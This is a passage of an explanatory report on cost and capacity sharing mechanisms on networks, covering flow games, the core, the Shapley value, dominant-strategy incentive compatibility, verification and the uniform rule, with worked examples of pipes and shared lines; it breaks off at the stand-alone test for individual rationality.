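# Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility and individual rationality in cost and capacity sharing mechanisms

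## Sharing revenue and cost on a network

Cost and capacity sharing mechanisms are rules for dividing money among people who depend on a common network. Sometimes these people each own part of the network, as when several firms each hold one stretch of a pipeline and the oil has to cross all of them. In other cases they want a network, such as a water main, to reach them and have to split the bill. A sensible division depends on facts that only the people themselves know, such as how much a pipe can carry or what a tap is worth to a household. The study of these rules is part of mechanism design, a branch of economics that grew out of Leonid Hurwicz's work around 1960. It borrows heavily from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share it.

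Most of the theory is based on two requirements for a sharing rule. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility means that telling the truth is each participant's best choice, whatever the others do. Individual rationality means that joining leaves no truthful participant worse off than staying out.

### Mechanisms, reports and payoffs

According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. On a network, each agent (a firm, a household, or anyone with an interest of its own) usually sends the organiser a short report about its private information, which may be true or false. The organiser then applies the published rule, which determines an outcome, such as which edges carry oil or which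 houses get water, and a payment to or from each agent. An edge owner's payoff is the money it receives minus its cost from the edge's use, and a user's payoff is the value it gets from the service minus the charge.

The organiser asks because there is often no other way to find out. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows*, point out that the owners may be the only people who know their capacities, and that even an owner whose capacity is public can choose to offer only part of it. Values are harder to observe than capacities, because an engineer can inspect a pipe but not what a connection is worth to a household.

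Participants may misreport because their reports affect how much they pay or receive. In two of the Nobel Prize examples, some insurance sellers exaggerate their costs to raise the price, and some beneficiaries of a joint project understate their benefits to contribute less. An organiser who trusts every report may therefore divide the wrong total or build the wrong pipe.

### Flows and cuts

A network in this literature consists of nodes joined by one-way edges, with one node as the source and another as the sink. Each edge has a capacity, the most it can carry in a given period. A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity, and the amount entering each node other than the source and sink must equal the amount leaving it. The value of the flow is the amount that reaches the sink.

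In the four-edge network, edges 1 and 2 both run from the source to a middle node, and edges 3 and 4 both run from there to the sink. Each edge has capacity 1. Sending one unit over edges 1 and 3 and another over edges 2 and 4 gives a flow of value 2. This is the maximum, since edges 1 and 2 can carry at most two units to the middle node.

The pair {1, 2} is a cut, meaning a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from source to sink. The capacity of a cut is the sum of the capacities of its members, here 2. Two confusingly similar terms come up constantly:

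- A minimal cut contains no unnecessary edge: put back any one of its members and a route reopens.
- A minimum cut has the least total capacity of all cuts.

In the four-edge network, the minimal cuts are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The set {1, 2, 3} is also a cut, but it isn't minimal because it remains a cut without edge 3. With unit capacities, both minimal cuts are also minimum cuts. If the capacity of edge 1 rises to 2, {1, 2} is still minimal, but its capacity is now 3, so only {3, 4} is a minimum cut. Whether a cut is minimal depends only on the network's layout, while whether it is minimum also depends on the capacities, which the owners report. Huang and colleagues warn that *Generalized Network Problems Yielding Totally Balanced Games* (Kalai and Zemel, 1982) uses "minimal cut" for what most of the literature now calls a minimum cut.

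One of the first recorded uses of these ideas was military. *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts* (Erickson, 2017) recounts how Theodore Harris, a US Air Force researcher, and Frank Ross, a retired general, wrote a classified report in the mid-1950s that modelled the railways between the Soviet Union and its Eastern European satellites as a network of 44 regions and 105 links. Essentially by trial and error, they found that trains could carry at most 163,000 tons into Europe. They also found the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose destruction would stop the traffic. They named this set "the bottleneck", and its capacity was also 163,000 tons.

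By the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Ford and Fulkerson first proved in 1954, the largest flow in any network equals the capacity of its minimum cut. Everything that arrives at the sink has to cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. To show that the largest flow reaches this limit, take a maximum flow and mark each node that extra material could still reach from the source, either over edges with spare capacity or by cancelling flow that edges already carry the other way. The sink is unmarked, since otherwise the flow could be increased, so the edges from marked to unmarked nodes form a cut. Each of these edges is full, since spare capacity would have put a mark on its far end, and nothing flows back from the unmarked side, since cancelling that flow would also have extended the marks. The whole flow therefore crosses this cut exactly once and fills it, so the flow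 equals the cut's capacity.

### What a group can earn

Suppose now that every edge has a different owner and that each unit of flow reaching the sink earns one unit of money. A coalition S is any group of owners, and its value, v(S), is the largest flow it could send over its own edges alone. If N is the set of all owners, v(N) is the revenue that the organiser has to divide. Kalai and Zemel (1982) introduced these games, now known as max-flow games or flow games, in *Totally Balanced Games and Games of Flow*.

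In the four-edge network, v(S) is the smaller of the number of edges S owns on the left and the number it owns on the right. Owners 1 and 2 together earn nothing, while owners 1 and 3 together earn 1. Adding owner 4 to {1, 3} changes nothing because edge 1 is still the coalition's only edge into the middle node. All four owners together earn 2.

Groups never lose by joining forces in such a game. If S and T have no member in common, then v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). Kroupa and Votroubek's *Flow Games* lists this property, called superadditivity, among the basic facts about every flow game. It holds because S and T own different edges, so they can run their separate flows at the same time and add up the revenue. Often they can earn much more together. Owners 1 and 2 earn nothing as a pair, and neither do owners 3 and 4, but all four together earn the full revenue of 2.

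### What it costs to reach a group

In cost sharing, by contrast, the agents are users who each either get access to a service or do not, and the coalition cost C(S) is the lowest cost of serving exactly the group S. In *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, Moulin and Shenker (1996) use access to a network as their standard case and mention water, telecommunications and multicast messages (one transmission sent to many receivers at once) as things the network might distribute.

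In the water-pipe example, Alice lives 8 km from a water source, George lives 7 km from it, and their houses are 2 km apart. Pipe costs 1,000 per kilometre, so connecting Alice alone costs 8,000 and connecting George alone costs 7,000. Connecting both costs 9,000, because one pipe can run to George and continue to Alice. This is 6,000 less than the 15,000 that two separate pipes would cost.

Costs of this kind are subadditive, meaning that C(S ∪ T) ≤ C(S) + C(T) for groups S and T with no common member. For most of their results, Moulin and Shenker make the stronger assumption that costs are submodular, so the extra cost of adding a given user never rises as the group already on the network grows. Their example is a tree of links from the source to the users, where each link has a fixed cost however many users it serves. With only two users, as in the water-pipe example, subadditivity and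 submodularity are equivalent.

An organiser building a pipe faces two decisions, each with its own standard. The first is whom to connect, and the choice is efficient if it maximises total value minus total cost. Suppose George would pay up to 7,500 for water. If the connection is worth 3,000 to Alice, connecting both yields a net value of 10,500 − 9,000 = 1,500, against 500 for George alone, so the pipe should go on to her house. If it is worth only 1,500 to her, connecting both yields a net value of zero, so the pipe should stop at George's. The efficient choice depends on whether Alice's value exceeds the 2,000 that her stretch of pipe costs, and only Alice knows her value.

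The second decision is who pays what. Charges are budget-balanced if they add up exactly to the cost, and in capacity sharing, payoffs are budget-balanced if they add up exactly to the revenue. How important this is depends on whether someone else can cover a deficit. Moulin and Shenker give the example of residents who want a local network of bicycle trails. The larger community can absorb a deficit if it lets the residents draw on its budget; otherwise, they have to cover the cost themselves. Many game theorists, including Huang and colleagues, call budget balance "efficiency". In capacity sharing, this imprecise usage does little harm as long as carrying flow costs nothing, because the efficient outcome is then the maximum flow.

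### The core

Many divisions satisfy budget balance. The core includes only those that give no group a reason to leave. A division of the revenue is in the core if it is budget-balanced and every coalition S receives at least v(S) in total. For costs, the requirement is that no coalition S pays more than C(S) in total. The idea goes back to Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and Donald Gillies gave it its game-theoretic form in 1959. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats the core mainly as a prediction that, where groups can form freely, a division outside it is not expected to last.

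In the water-pipe example, a division of the cost is in the core if Alice pays at most 8,000, George pays at most 7,000, and together they pay 9,000. Alice's charge can therefore be anything from 2,000 to 8,000, with George paying the rest.

In the four-edge network, the owners receive payoffs x₁ to x₄. Owners 1 and 3 can earn 1 without the others, and so can owners 2 and 4, so each pair must receive at least 1. Only 2 is available in total, so each pair receives exactly 1. The same reasoning applies to the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3}, so x₃ and x₄ both equal 1 − x₁, and x₂ equals x₁. The core therefore consists of all vectors (a, a, 1 − a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1. It ranges from giving everything to the two owners on the left to giving everything to the two on the right.

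Some games have an empty core. In Serrano's example, three players vote by majority over a prize of 1, so any two of them can seize it. Each pair would have to receive at least 1, which requires a total of 1.5, but only 1 is available. Kalai and Zemel proved that flow games always have a nonempty core, and the max-flow min-cut theorem shows why. One core allocation pays each owner of an edge in a chosen minimum cut that edge's capacity and pays everyone else nothing. The payments add up to the capacity of the cut, which equals v(N) by the theorem. For any group S, removing the cut edges that S owns disconnects S's own part of the network, so v(S) is at most the total capacity of those edges. S receives exactly that total, so it cannot gain by leaving.

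When every edge has capacity 1, the core consists of exactly the weighted averages of these payments to minimum cuts, a theorem of Kalai and Zemel that Kern and Paulusma (2009) restate in *On the Core and f-Nucleolus of Flow Games*. In the four-edge network, the two minimum cuts give (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and averaging them with weights a and 1 − a produces the core found above. When capacities are unequal, the core can contain other divisions. If edges of capacity 1 and 2 run side by side into a single edge of capacity 2, the only minimum cut is that last edge, which gives (0, 0, 2), but the core also contains (0, 1, 1).

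Xiao, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games*, state Kalai and Zemel's result for the whole class of flow games. If a player may own several edges, the flow games are exactly the non-negative totally balanced games. These are the games with no negative values in which every coalition, taken as a game by itself, has a non-empty core. Flow games with one edge per owner are a special case.

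The ownership assumption matters because some real networks contain public edges, which anyone may use. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studies such networks and cites the result that, with unit capacities, the core is nonempty only if some minimum cut contains no public edge. The core is empty, for example, if two private edges with different owners lead to one public edge and all three have capacity 1. Either owner can earn 1 alone, but the two together also earn only 1, so no division gives each owner as much as they could earn alone.

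### The Shapley value

The core usually contains a range of divisions, but a sharing rule must specify one. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 doctoral thesis. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Suppose the agents arrive one by one in random order, and each is credited with the value it adds to the group already there. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. When costs are shared, each agent is charged the average cost its arrival adds.

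The water-pipe example has only two orders. If Alice comes first, she accounts for 8,000 and George for the remaining 1,000. If George comes first, he accounts for 7,000 and Alice for 2,000. Alice's average is (8,000 + 2,000)/2 = 5,000 and George's is (1,000 + 7,000)/2 = 4,000. Each pays 3,000 less than a pipe of their own would cost, so they split the saving of 6,000 evenly.

For larger groups it is quicker to sort the orders by who comes before agent i. With n agents in all, the formula is

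φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of its members. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can line up in |S|! ways, the agents who come after i can line up in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders altogether.

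In the four-edge network, owner 1 adds a unit on arrival only when the earlier arrivals hold more edges on the right than on the left, which happens if they are {3}, {4}, {3, 4} or {2, 3, 4}. These coalitions have weights 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so owner 1's Shapley value is their sum, 1/2. The four owners are in symmetrical positions, so the others also have a Shapley value of 1/2. This is the core division with a = 1/2.

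The Shapley value and the core do not always agree. If edge 4 is removed, two unit edges feed a single unit edge 3, and the revenue falls to 1. Owners 1 and 3 can earn all of it without owner 2, so owner 2 must receive nothing in the core. The same reasoning applies to owner 1, and the only core division is (0, 0, 1). The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which give owners 1 and 3 a total of 5/6, less than the 1 they could earn on their own. Anyone worried about groups breaking away will see this as a serious defect, but those who think owners 1 and 2 deserve something for offering a route that the flow needs will prefer the Shapley value. Serrano presents it as an answer to the question of what people ought to receive.

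Xiao and colleagues worked out when a flow game is convex, meaning that the value an owner adds to a group never shrinks as the group grows. In a convex game, the Shapley value always lies in the core. When each owner has one edge, their condition is that all source-to-sink paths that visit no node twice can carry their full capacity at once. The four-edge network fails this condition because its four paths would need room for four units and only two can pass. Its Shapley value still lies in the core, so convexity is sufficient for this but not necessary.

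A more practical problem is that averaging over every order of the players soon takes too long to compute. Kroupa and Votroubek calculate that a program that handled ten players in a millisecond would need 21 years for twenty. They suggest estimating the value from a random sample of orders instead.

### Four things the organiser cannot see

All these calculations take the capacities, costs and values as given. In practice the organiser computes v(S) and C(S) from agents' reports, so a false report changes the game and every agent's share. Whether an agent is tempted to overstate or understate depends on what it knows or controls. Huang and colleagues make the common assumption that owners can understate their capacities but not overstate them. This seems reasonable where the organiser can test a reported capacity by sending that much flow.

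| Private information | Who holds it | The lie it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | An owner who shares in the revenue | Report less than the edge can carry, so that it looks like part of the bottleneck |
| Cost per unit of use | An owner whom the organiser pays to carry flow | Report a higher cost to obtain a higher payment |
| Value for service | A user who shares in the cost | Report a lower value to obtain a lower charge |
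| Links that an agent can cut | A user whose link may also help to connect others | Hide or cut the link if its absence would lower the user's own charge |

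## When truth is the best report whatever others do

It is usually simpler for an organiser to choose a rule that removes the incentive to lie than to try to catch each of the lies in the table above. The usual standard for such a rule is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), which requires that no participant can gain by lying, even if everyone else is lying.

### The definition

Take an owner i whose edge has capacity cᵢ. The owner reports ĉᵢ, the other owners send a list of reports ĉ₋ᵢ, and the rule pays owner i the amount φᵢ(ĉᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ). The rule is DSIC if

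φᵢ(cᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≥ φᵢ(ĉᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ)

for every owner i, every capacity cᵢ that the owner might have, every other report ĉᵢ that it could make, and every list ĉ₋ᵢ that the others might send.

The final "every" makes the condition hard to meet. Under almost any rule, an owner who knew the others' reports could work out a best reply, but that reply might change with the reports. A DSIC rule makes the truth a best reply to every list of the others' reports. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, points out the practical benefit that agents need to know only their own preferences to find their best choice.

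For users, the payoff is value minus charge, a form that economists call quasi-linear utility. Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defines dominant strategies for this case. If the reported values v̂ lead to the outcome f(v̂) and a charge pᵢ(v̂) for agent i, truthful reporting is dominant when

vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v̂₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v̂₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(v̂ᵢ, v̂₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(v̂ᵢ, v̂₋ᵢ),

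again for every agent, true value, false report and list of others' reports. The true value vᵢ appears outside the brackets on both sides, because a lie changes what the agent gets and pays but not what the outcome is worth to it.

In the water-pipe example, suppose George would pay up to 7,500, and the organiser connects him at a fixed price of 7,000 if he reports at least that much. He gains 500 by reporting truthfully, and any other report gains him either 500 or nothing. If the organiser instead charged him whatever he reported, he would gain nothing by reporting truthfully and 500 by reporting 7,000, so only the fixed price is DSIC. DSIC allows some false reports to do as well as the truth, as they do here under the fixed price, but strict DSIC does not.

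### Weaker and stronger standards

A weaker standard requires only that truth be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is truthful. Suppose Ada wants 8 units of capacity on a shared line, Ben wants 4 and Cora wants 2, and the organiser divides 14 units in proportion to their claims. If all three tell the truth, they get what they want, so truth is a Nash equilibrium. But if Ada claims 16, perhaps by mistake, Ben's honest claim of 4 brings him only 14 × 4/22 = 2.55 units. He could get 14 × 7/25 = 3.92 by claiming 7, so truth is best for him only if he believes that the others will be truthful too.

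Huang and colleagues define both a Nash and a dominant-strategy version of truthfulness for capacity reports. The two are equivalent if truth must be a Nash equilibrium for every possible combination of true capacities. Any reports the others could send would be truthful for some combination, so an owner's honest report must be a best reply to them. This argument holds only if the others' private information affects the owner solely through their reports, as it does when owners simply divide revenue.

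Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker still. It requires only that truth give an agent the highest payoff on average, given what the agent believes about the others' private information and assuming that they report it honestly. Suppose a lie would gain George 100 if Alice's value for water is high but lose him 200 if it is low. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he would lose 50 on average by lying, so he tells the truth. If he thinks the chance of a high value is more than two in three, he lies. An organiser who relies on this standard therefore has to know what the agents believe, whereas a DSIC rule meets the standard whatever they believe.

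Under DSIC, an agent doesn't need beliefs about what others will do, but still has to see that truth is dominant, which can be surprisingly hard. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Truth is dominant because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. But a bidder who values the item at 7 may notice that an honest bid could win nothing, while a bid of 9 might win the item for almost nothing. To see that 9 is never better than 7, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

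The best strategy is much easier to see in an ascending auction. The price rises until one bidder is left, and someone who values the item at 7 can see that they risk nothing by staying in below that price and can only lose money by staying in above it. Shengwu Li's concept of obvious strategyproofness (2017) captures this difference. As Ron explains, the worst result of following an obviously dominant strategy is at least as good as the best result of any alternative.

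However, requiring an auction to be obviously strategy-proof can reduce the total value it guarantees. Ron considers deterministic auctions of several items in which no bidder ever loses by taking part or receives money. With two items and two bidders, an ordinary dominant-strategy auction achieves the greatest possible total value, but no obviously strategy-proof auction of this kind can guarantee more than half of it. This limit holds even when each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items.

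### The revelation principle

The mechanisms so far have been direct, meaning that agents only report their private information, but a mechanism could also use several rounds of bidding or other kinds of messages. By the revelation principle, these do not expand what an organiser can achieve in dominant strategies. If agents have dominant strategies in some mechanism, a direct mechanism can produce the same outcomes with truth as a dominant strategy.

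To prove this, suppose each agent i in the original mechanism has a dominant strategy sᵢ that turns its private information into messages. We can build a direct mechanism that asks the agents for their private information, applies sᵢ to each agent i's report and then runs the original mechanism. If an agent with information t gained by reporting t′, it would also have gained in the original mechanism by playing sᵢ(t′) instead of sᵢ(t). This is impossible because sᵢ is dominant.

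The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and notes that several researchers independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium a few years later. It also explains that researchers first solve the well-defined mathematical problem of finding the best direct mechanism, then translate the result into something more realistic, because direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions. The translation matters because the direct version of a mechanism produces the same outcomes but can make the best strategy less obvious to participants, as when an ascending auction is converted into a sealed-bid one.

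The principle can fail if some lies are impossible, as Green and Laffont (1986) showed in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through their example, adapted here to pipes. Suppose an edge has capacity 1, 2 or 3, and an inspection catches an exaggeration of two units but not of one. The organiser wants to pay a bonus only to owners with capacity 2 or 3. It can do this by paying everyone who reports 3, because an owner with capacity 2 can exaggerate to 3 and an owner with capacity 1 cannot. No truthful rule can do the same, because it would have to pay the bonus for a report of 2, and an owner with capacity 1 would then report 2. The proof above fails here because an owner with capacity 1 who reports 2 gets the direct mechanism to send the message 3, which that owner could not have sent.

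Green and Laffont found that the principle still holds under a "nested range condition", which requires that if a can pass for b and b can pass for c, then a can also pass for c. The inspection in the example violates this condition, but pure understatement satisfies it, since an owner who can hide one unit can also hide two. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) includes the same requirement in its general model of verification to express the idea that "evidence may be withheld but not fabricated".

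Strausz argues that the principle holds whenever the organiser treats evidence as part of the outcome. In the pipe example, the organiser would ask owners for an unverified claim and then require everyone who claims 2 or 3 to pass the inspection for 3. An owner with capacity 2 could then tell the truth and still collect the bonus.

### When owners can only understate

As before, owners can understate their capacity but not overstate it. If carrying flow costs them nothing, a rule is DSIC exactly when each owner's payoff never falls as its own report rises, whatever the others report.

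An owner can report at most their true capacity, so if the payoff never falls as the report rises, no lower report can give a higher payoff than the truth, and the rule is DSIC. Conversely, suppose the rule is DSIC and take any two reports a < b. An owner whose true capacity is b could report a, and DSIC implies that this gives no higher payoff than reporting b, so φᵢ(b, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≥ φᵢ(a, ĉ₋ᵢ). This holds for all a < b and all ĉ₋ᵢ, so the payoff never falls as the report rises.

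If the capacity of edge 1 in the four-edge network rises to 2, the revenue is still 2, because edges 3 and 4 can carry only two units. Under a rule that divides the revenue in proportion to reported capacity, owner 1 gets 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 by telling the truth and 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 by reporting 1. This rule passes the test on any network, because a higher report never reduces the revenue and always increases the owner's fraction of it. The Shapley and minimal-cut mechanisms also pass the test.

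Another organiser might divide the revenue in inverse proportion to capacity, on the view that scarce edges deserve more. This rule fails the test because it rewards owners for hiding capacity. If owner 1 reports truthfully, its weight is 1/2 and the others have a weight of 1 each, so it gets 2 × 0.5/3.5 = 0.29. If it reports a capacity of 1, it gets 0.5.

The test no longer works if carrying flow is costly. Suppose a higher report increases an owner's payment by 0.3 but brings extra flow that costs 0.4 to carry. The payment passes the test, but the owner still prefers to understate. Payments then have to account for the cost of use, as the integral payment formula does for private costs.

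### Why exaggeration has to be impossible

The test depends heavily on the assumption that owners cannot exaggerate their capacity. If they could report any capacity, an owner with capacity a could imitate one with capacity b, and vice versa. DSIC would then require both reports to yield the same payoff, so an owner's payoff couldn't depend on its own report. Any rule that pays more for higher reports therefore gives owners a reason to exaggerate unless someone checks the reports.

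Under the proportional rule, owner 1, with a true capacity of 2, could report 10 and raise its payoff from 0.8 to 2 × 10/13 = 1.54. Ordinary operation would never expose this lie, because at most two units can leave the middle node, so edge 1 never has to carry more than its true capacity. To detect it, the organiser has to test the edge separately by sending the full reported amount through it. The assumption is plausible where such tests are easy, as they might be for a pipe that the organiser can isolate, and much less plausible where a test would interrupt the service.

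Verification of this kind can partly replace payments because, as *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) notes, a designer doesn't have to provide incentives against lies that verification already rules out. For capacities, it rules out exaggeration, so the designer only has to deter understatement. Some mechanisms check agents only after the outcome. In Nisan and Ronen's (2001) model, discussed in *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* (2012), the organiser learns each agent's true type for the goods that agent received, then settles the payments. A network provides less information, because the flow on an edge shows only that the edge can carry at least that much.

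Random checks can also be enough. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study agents who always want a higher grade, such as students who mark their own home exams. Each agent has a competence t between 0 and 1 and reports r. The mechanism sets a floor γ and a penalty ξ. Anyone who reports γ or less gets a grade of γ without an audit. Anyone who reports more gets r, but the organiser audits the report with probability q = (r − γ)/(r + ξ) and gives a liar −ξ. The expected grade from a lie above the floor is therefore

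(1 − q)r − qξ = r − q(r + ξ) = γ,

however large the lie. A truthful agent gets the larger of t and γ, so lying never helps.

If the floor is 0.4 and there is no penalty beyond losing the grade, the organiser has to audit half of all reports of 0.8. A penalty of 0.8 cuts this to a quarter. But a floor gives everyone below it more than they deserve. Meir and colleagues proved that this trade-off is the best available. For any mechanism with the same limit on penalties in which truth is dominant and truthful agents never lose out, one of theirs needs no more audits and causes no more overpayment. The proof assumes that audits are exact, which seems more realistic for a pipe than for an exam, where a good student can have a bad day. The formula would also need adapting for owners who divide a common revenue, because one owner's exaggeration, unlike a student's, changes the others' payoffs.

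### Sharing out a shortage

No test can verify how much capacity a user wants, so Ben can claim to want more or less than 4 units and nobody can prove him wrong. Suppose the line has only 10 units to share among Ada, Ben and Cora, who still want 8, 4 and 2, and that no money changes hands. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that more capacity is better up to the amount a user wants and worse beyond it. Some restriction like this is essential because, as Sprumont recalls, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that without one, every strategy-proof voting scheme with more than two alternatives makes one voter a dictator.

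Proportional rationing gives Ada 5.71, Ben 2.86 and Cora 1.43. If Ben claims 6, the claims add up to 16 and he gets 10 × 6/16 = 3.75, which is much closer to the 4 he wants. A claim of 6.67 would get him exactly 4. The others can do the same. The three want 14 units in total, so someone always has less than they want and can get more by raising their claim, which means that no Nash equilibrium exists if claims have no upper limit. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found this problem among retailers who order from a supplier with limited stock. Where there is no equilibrium, a retailer can justify any order above its real needs.

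In a surplus, users can gain by understating what they want. Suppose three users must do 17 hours of maintenance between them and would like to do 8, 4 and 2 hours. Proportional division gives Ben, who wants 4, 4.86 hours, but he can reduce this to 3.92 by claiming to want only 3. The Zaragoza Logistics Center describes the same pattern in supply chains, where proportional allocation encourages retailers to inflate their orders in a shortage and deflate them in a surplus.

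### The uniform rule

The uniform rule removes both temptations. In a shortage, it sets a common ceiling λ, chosen so that the shares add up to the capacity, and gives each user the smaller of their claim and λ. Here the ceiling is 4, so Ada gets 4, Ben 4 and Cora 2. In a surplus, the rule sets a common floor and gives each user the larger of their claim and the floor. In the maintenance example the floor is 4.5 hours, so Ada does 8 hours and the others do 4.5 each.

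Ben and Cora get exactly what they want from the 10 units, so they have no reason to lie. Only Ada wants more. Raising her claim doesn't help, because she is already at the ceiling and a larger claim doesn't raise it. If she claims less than 4, the claims add up to less than 10 and the rule for a surplus applies. Ben and Cora then get at least what they claimed, which leaves at most 4 for Ada.

The same reasoning works in general. In a shortage, only a user at the ceiling could want to lie, and claiming more does not change the ceiling. If the user claims less than the ceiling and the shortage remains, the user gets no more than the claim. If the lower claim creates a surplus, everyone else gets at least as much as before, leaving no more for this user. The same argument covers a surplus, with the directions reversed.

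Sprumont's proof contains another way to see this. Once the others have made their claims, the range of shares a user can get is fixed, and the uniform rule gives the user the share in that range closest to their claim. Ada's range runs from 3 to 4, Ben's from 0 to 4 and Cora's from 0 to 3.33. Users can't change their own range, so they do best by claiming the amount they truly want. Proportional rationing gives Ben a wider range, since he could get any amount below 10 with a suitable claim. But it doesn't give him the amount he claims, so he has to work out which false claim leads to the share he wants.

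Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only one that is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous. Efficiency here means that nobody gets more than they want in a shortage or less than they want in a surplus, and anonymity means that names don't matter. His theorem also holds if envy-freeness replaces anonymity, so that nobody prefers another user's share to their own. Dropping any one requirement lets in other rules, as three of his examples show when applied to the 10 units:

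| Rule | Ada, Ben, Cora | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | Efficiency: Cora gets more than she wants |
| Proportional rationing | 5.71, 2.86, 1.43 | Strategyproofness |
| Queue, with Ada first | 8, 2, 0 | Anonymity |
| Uniform rule | 4, 4, 2 | None of the three |

*Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) weakens truthfulness to the requirement that a rule have no obvious manipulations. The uniform rule is still the only efficient rule that meets this requirement, guarantees everyone at least the welfare of an equal share, and leaves the remaining agents' shares unchanged when some agents depart with theirs.

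Truthful rationing can still be inefficient. The uniform rule doesn't take account of how much people value each unit of capacity, so Ada gets 4 units even if each is worth three times as much to her as to Ben. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) proves a general version of this for retailers who share a supplier's stock. Some rules lead them to order exactly what they need, but none of these rules maximises their total profit.

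### Uniform sharing on a network

Sprumont's model limits only the total, but a network can also limit what particular groups receive, which makes efficiency more complicated. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which four partners divide 100 shares and no two of them may hold more than 66 together. They want 10, 15, 35 and 40. Hervé Moulin's uniform-gains rule, which agrees with the uniform rule when there are no extra limits, starts from 25 each and moves everyone towards the amount they want as evenly as possible. It stops at 17, 17, 33 and 33, where the last two partners reach their joint limit. The first two partners have more than they want and the last two have less, yet no change could help one partner without hurting another.

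Chen proved that for two to six agents, uniform gains is the only efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof rule under any bounded convex constraints that treat the agents alike. For larger groups, the proof also assumes that the only part of an agent's preferences that can affect its share is its preferred amount. It is still unknown whether the result holds without that assumption.

Real networks rarely constrain every user in the same way. Suppose Ada can draw only on a station with 3 units, while Ben and Cora share another station with 7. Ada is short by 5 units, but the other station has one unit too many. Bochet and colleagues extended the uniform rule to networks like this, in which suppliers can send only to certain users. Their egalitarian rule makes the shares as equal as the links and efficiency allow. Szwagrzak (2014), in *Strategy-proof market clearing mechanisms*, reports that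 when the stocks are fixed, the egalitarian rule is the only efficient and strategy-proof rule that treats equals equally. He also describes a much larger family of strategy-proof rules for organisers who want to favour some users or have to allocate whole units.

Under the egalitarian rule, however, shares may change if the organiser settles the flow on one link, removes that link and applies the rule again to what remains. Chandramouli and Sethuraman (2013), in *Strategyproof and Consistent Rules for Bipartite Flow Problems*, avoid this problem with an "edge-fair" rule. Among all maximum flows, it makes the smallest flow on any link as large as possible, fixes the flow on links that cannot carry more, and repeats the process with the rest. Suppliers and users cannot gain, individually or in groups, by misreporting the amounts they want to send or receive. The same procedure can also divide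 a maximum flow among agents who control the links and have a preferred amount of traffic.

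## Doing at least as well as alone

A truthful rule can still give agents no reason to join. For example, if an organiser kept all the revenue and paid the owners nothing, no owner could gain by lying or by joining. Individual rationality (IR) ensures that truthful agents do not lose by joining, but it does not specify how much they know when they compare joining with staying out, or what they would get by staying out.

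### Three moments and two benchmarks

Economists distinguish three versions of individual rationality (IR) by when agents compare joining with acting alone. Ex ante IR means that agents who don't yet know their own private information expect to do at least as well by joining. Interim IR means that agents expect this once they know their own information but not the others'. Ex post IR means that agents do at least as well after everyone has reported, whatever the reports are.

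Suppose an owner's pipe runs straight from source to sink and is equally likely to have capacity 1 or 3, so the owner would earn 1 or 3 alone. A flat payment of 2 is ex ante individually rational (IR), because the owner would earn 2 alone on average. It isn't interim IR, because an owner who knows that the capacity is 3 would refuse. Under another rule, the organiser pays 1 for a capacity of 1, and either 2 or 4 for a capacity of 3, depending on what the others report. If 2 and 4 are equally likely, an owner with capacity 3 expects 3 and joins, so the rule is interim IR. But it isn't ex post IR, because half the time this owner gets 2 when it would have earned 3 alone.

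Interim IR may be enough when owners sign a binding contract before they see the result. Ex post IR fits naturally with DSIC because neither depends on what agents believe about each other, and the rest of this report uses ex post IR.

The other choice is the benchmark against which to compare an agent's payoff. Auction models often set the outside payoff at zero, because a bidder who does not take part gets nothing. On a network, an agent may have a better alternative. In the water-pipe example, George values water at 7,500 and could build his own pipe for 7,000, for a gain of 500. A charge of 7,200 would leave him with 300, which is more than zero but less than he could gain alone. Alice values water at 3,000 and would have to pay 8,000 for her own pipe, so she would not build one, and both benchmarks are zero for her.

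### The stand-alone tests

When owners share revenue, the stand-alone test is

φᵢ(cᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≥ v({i})

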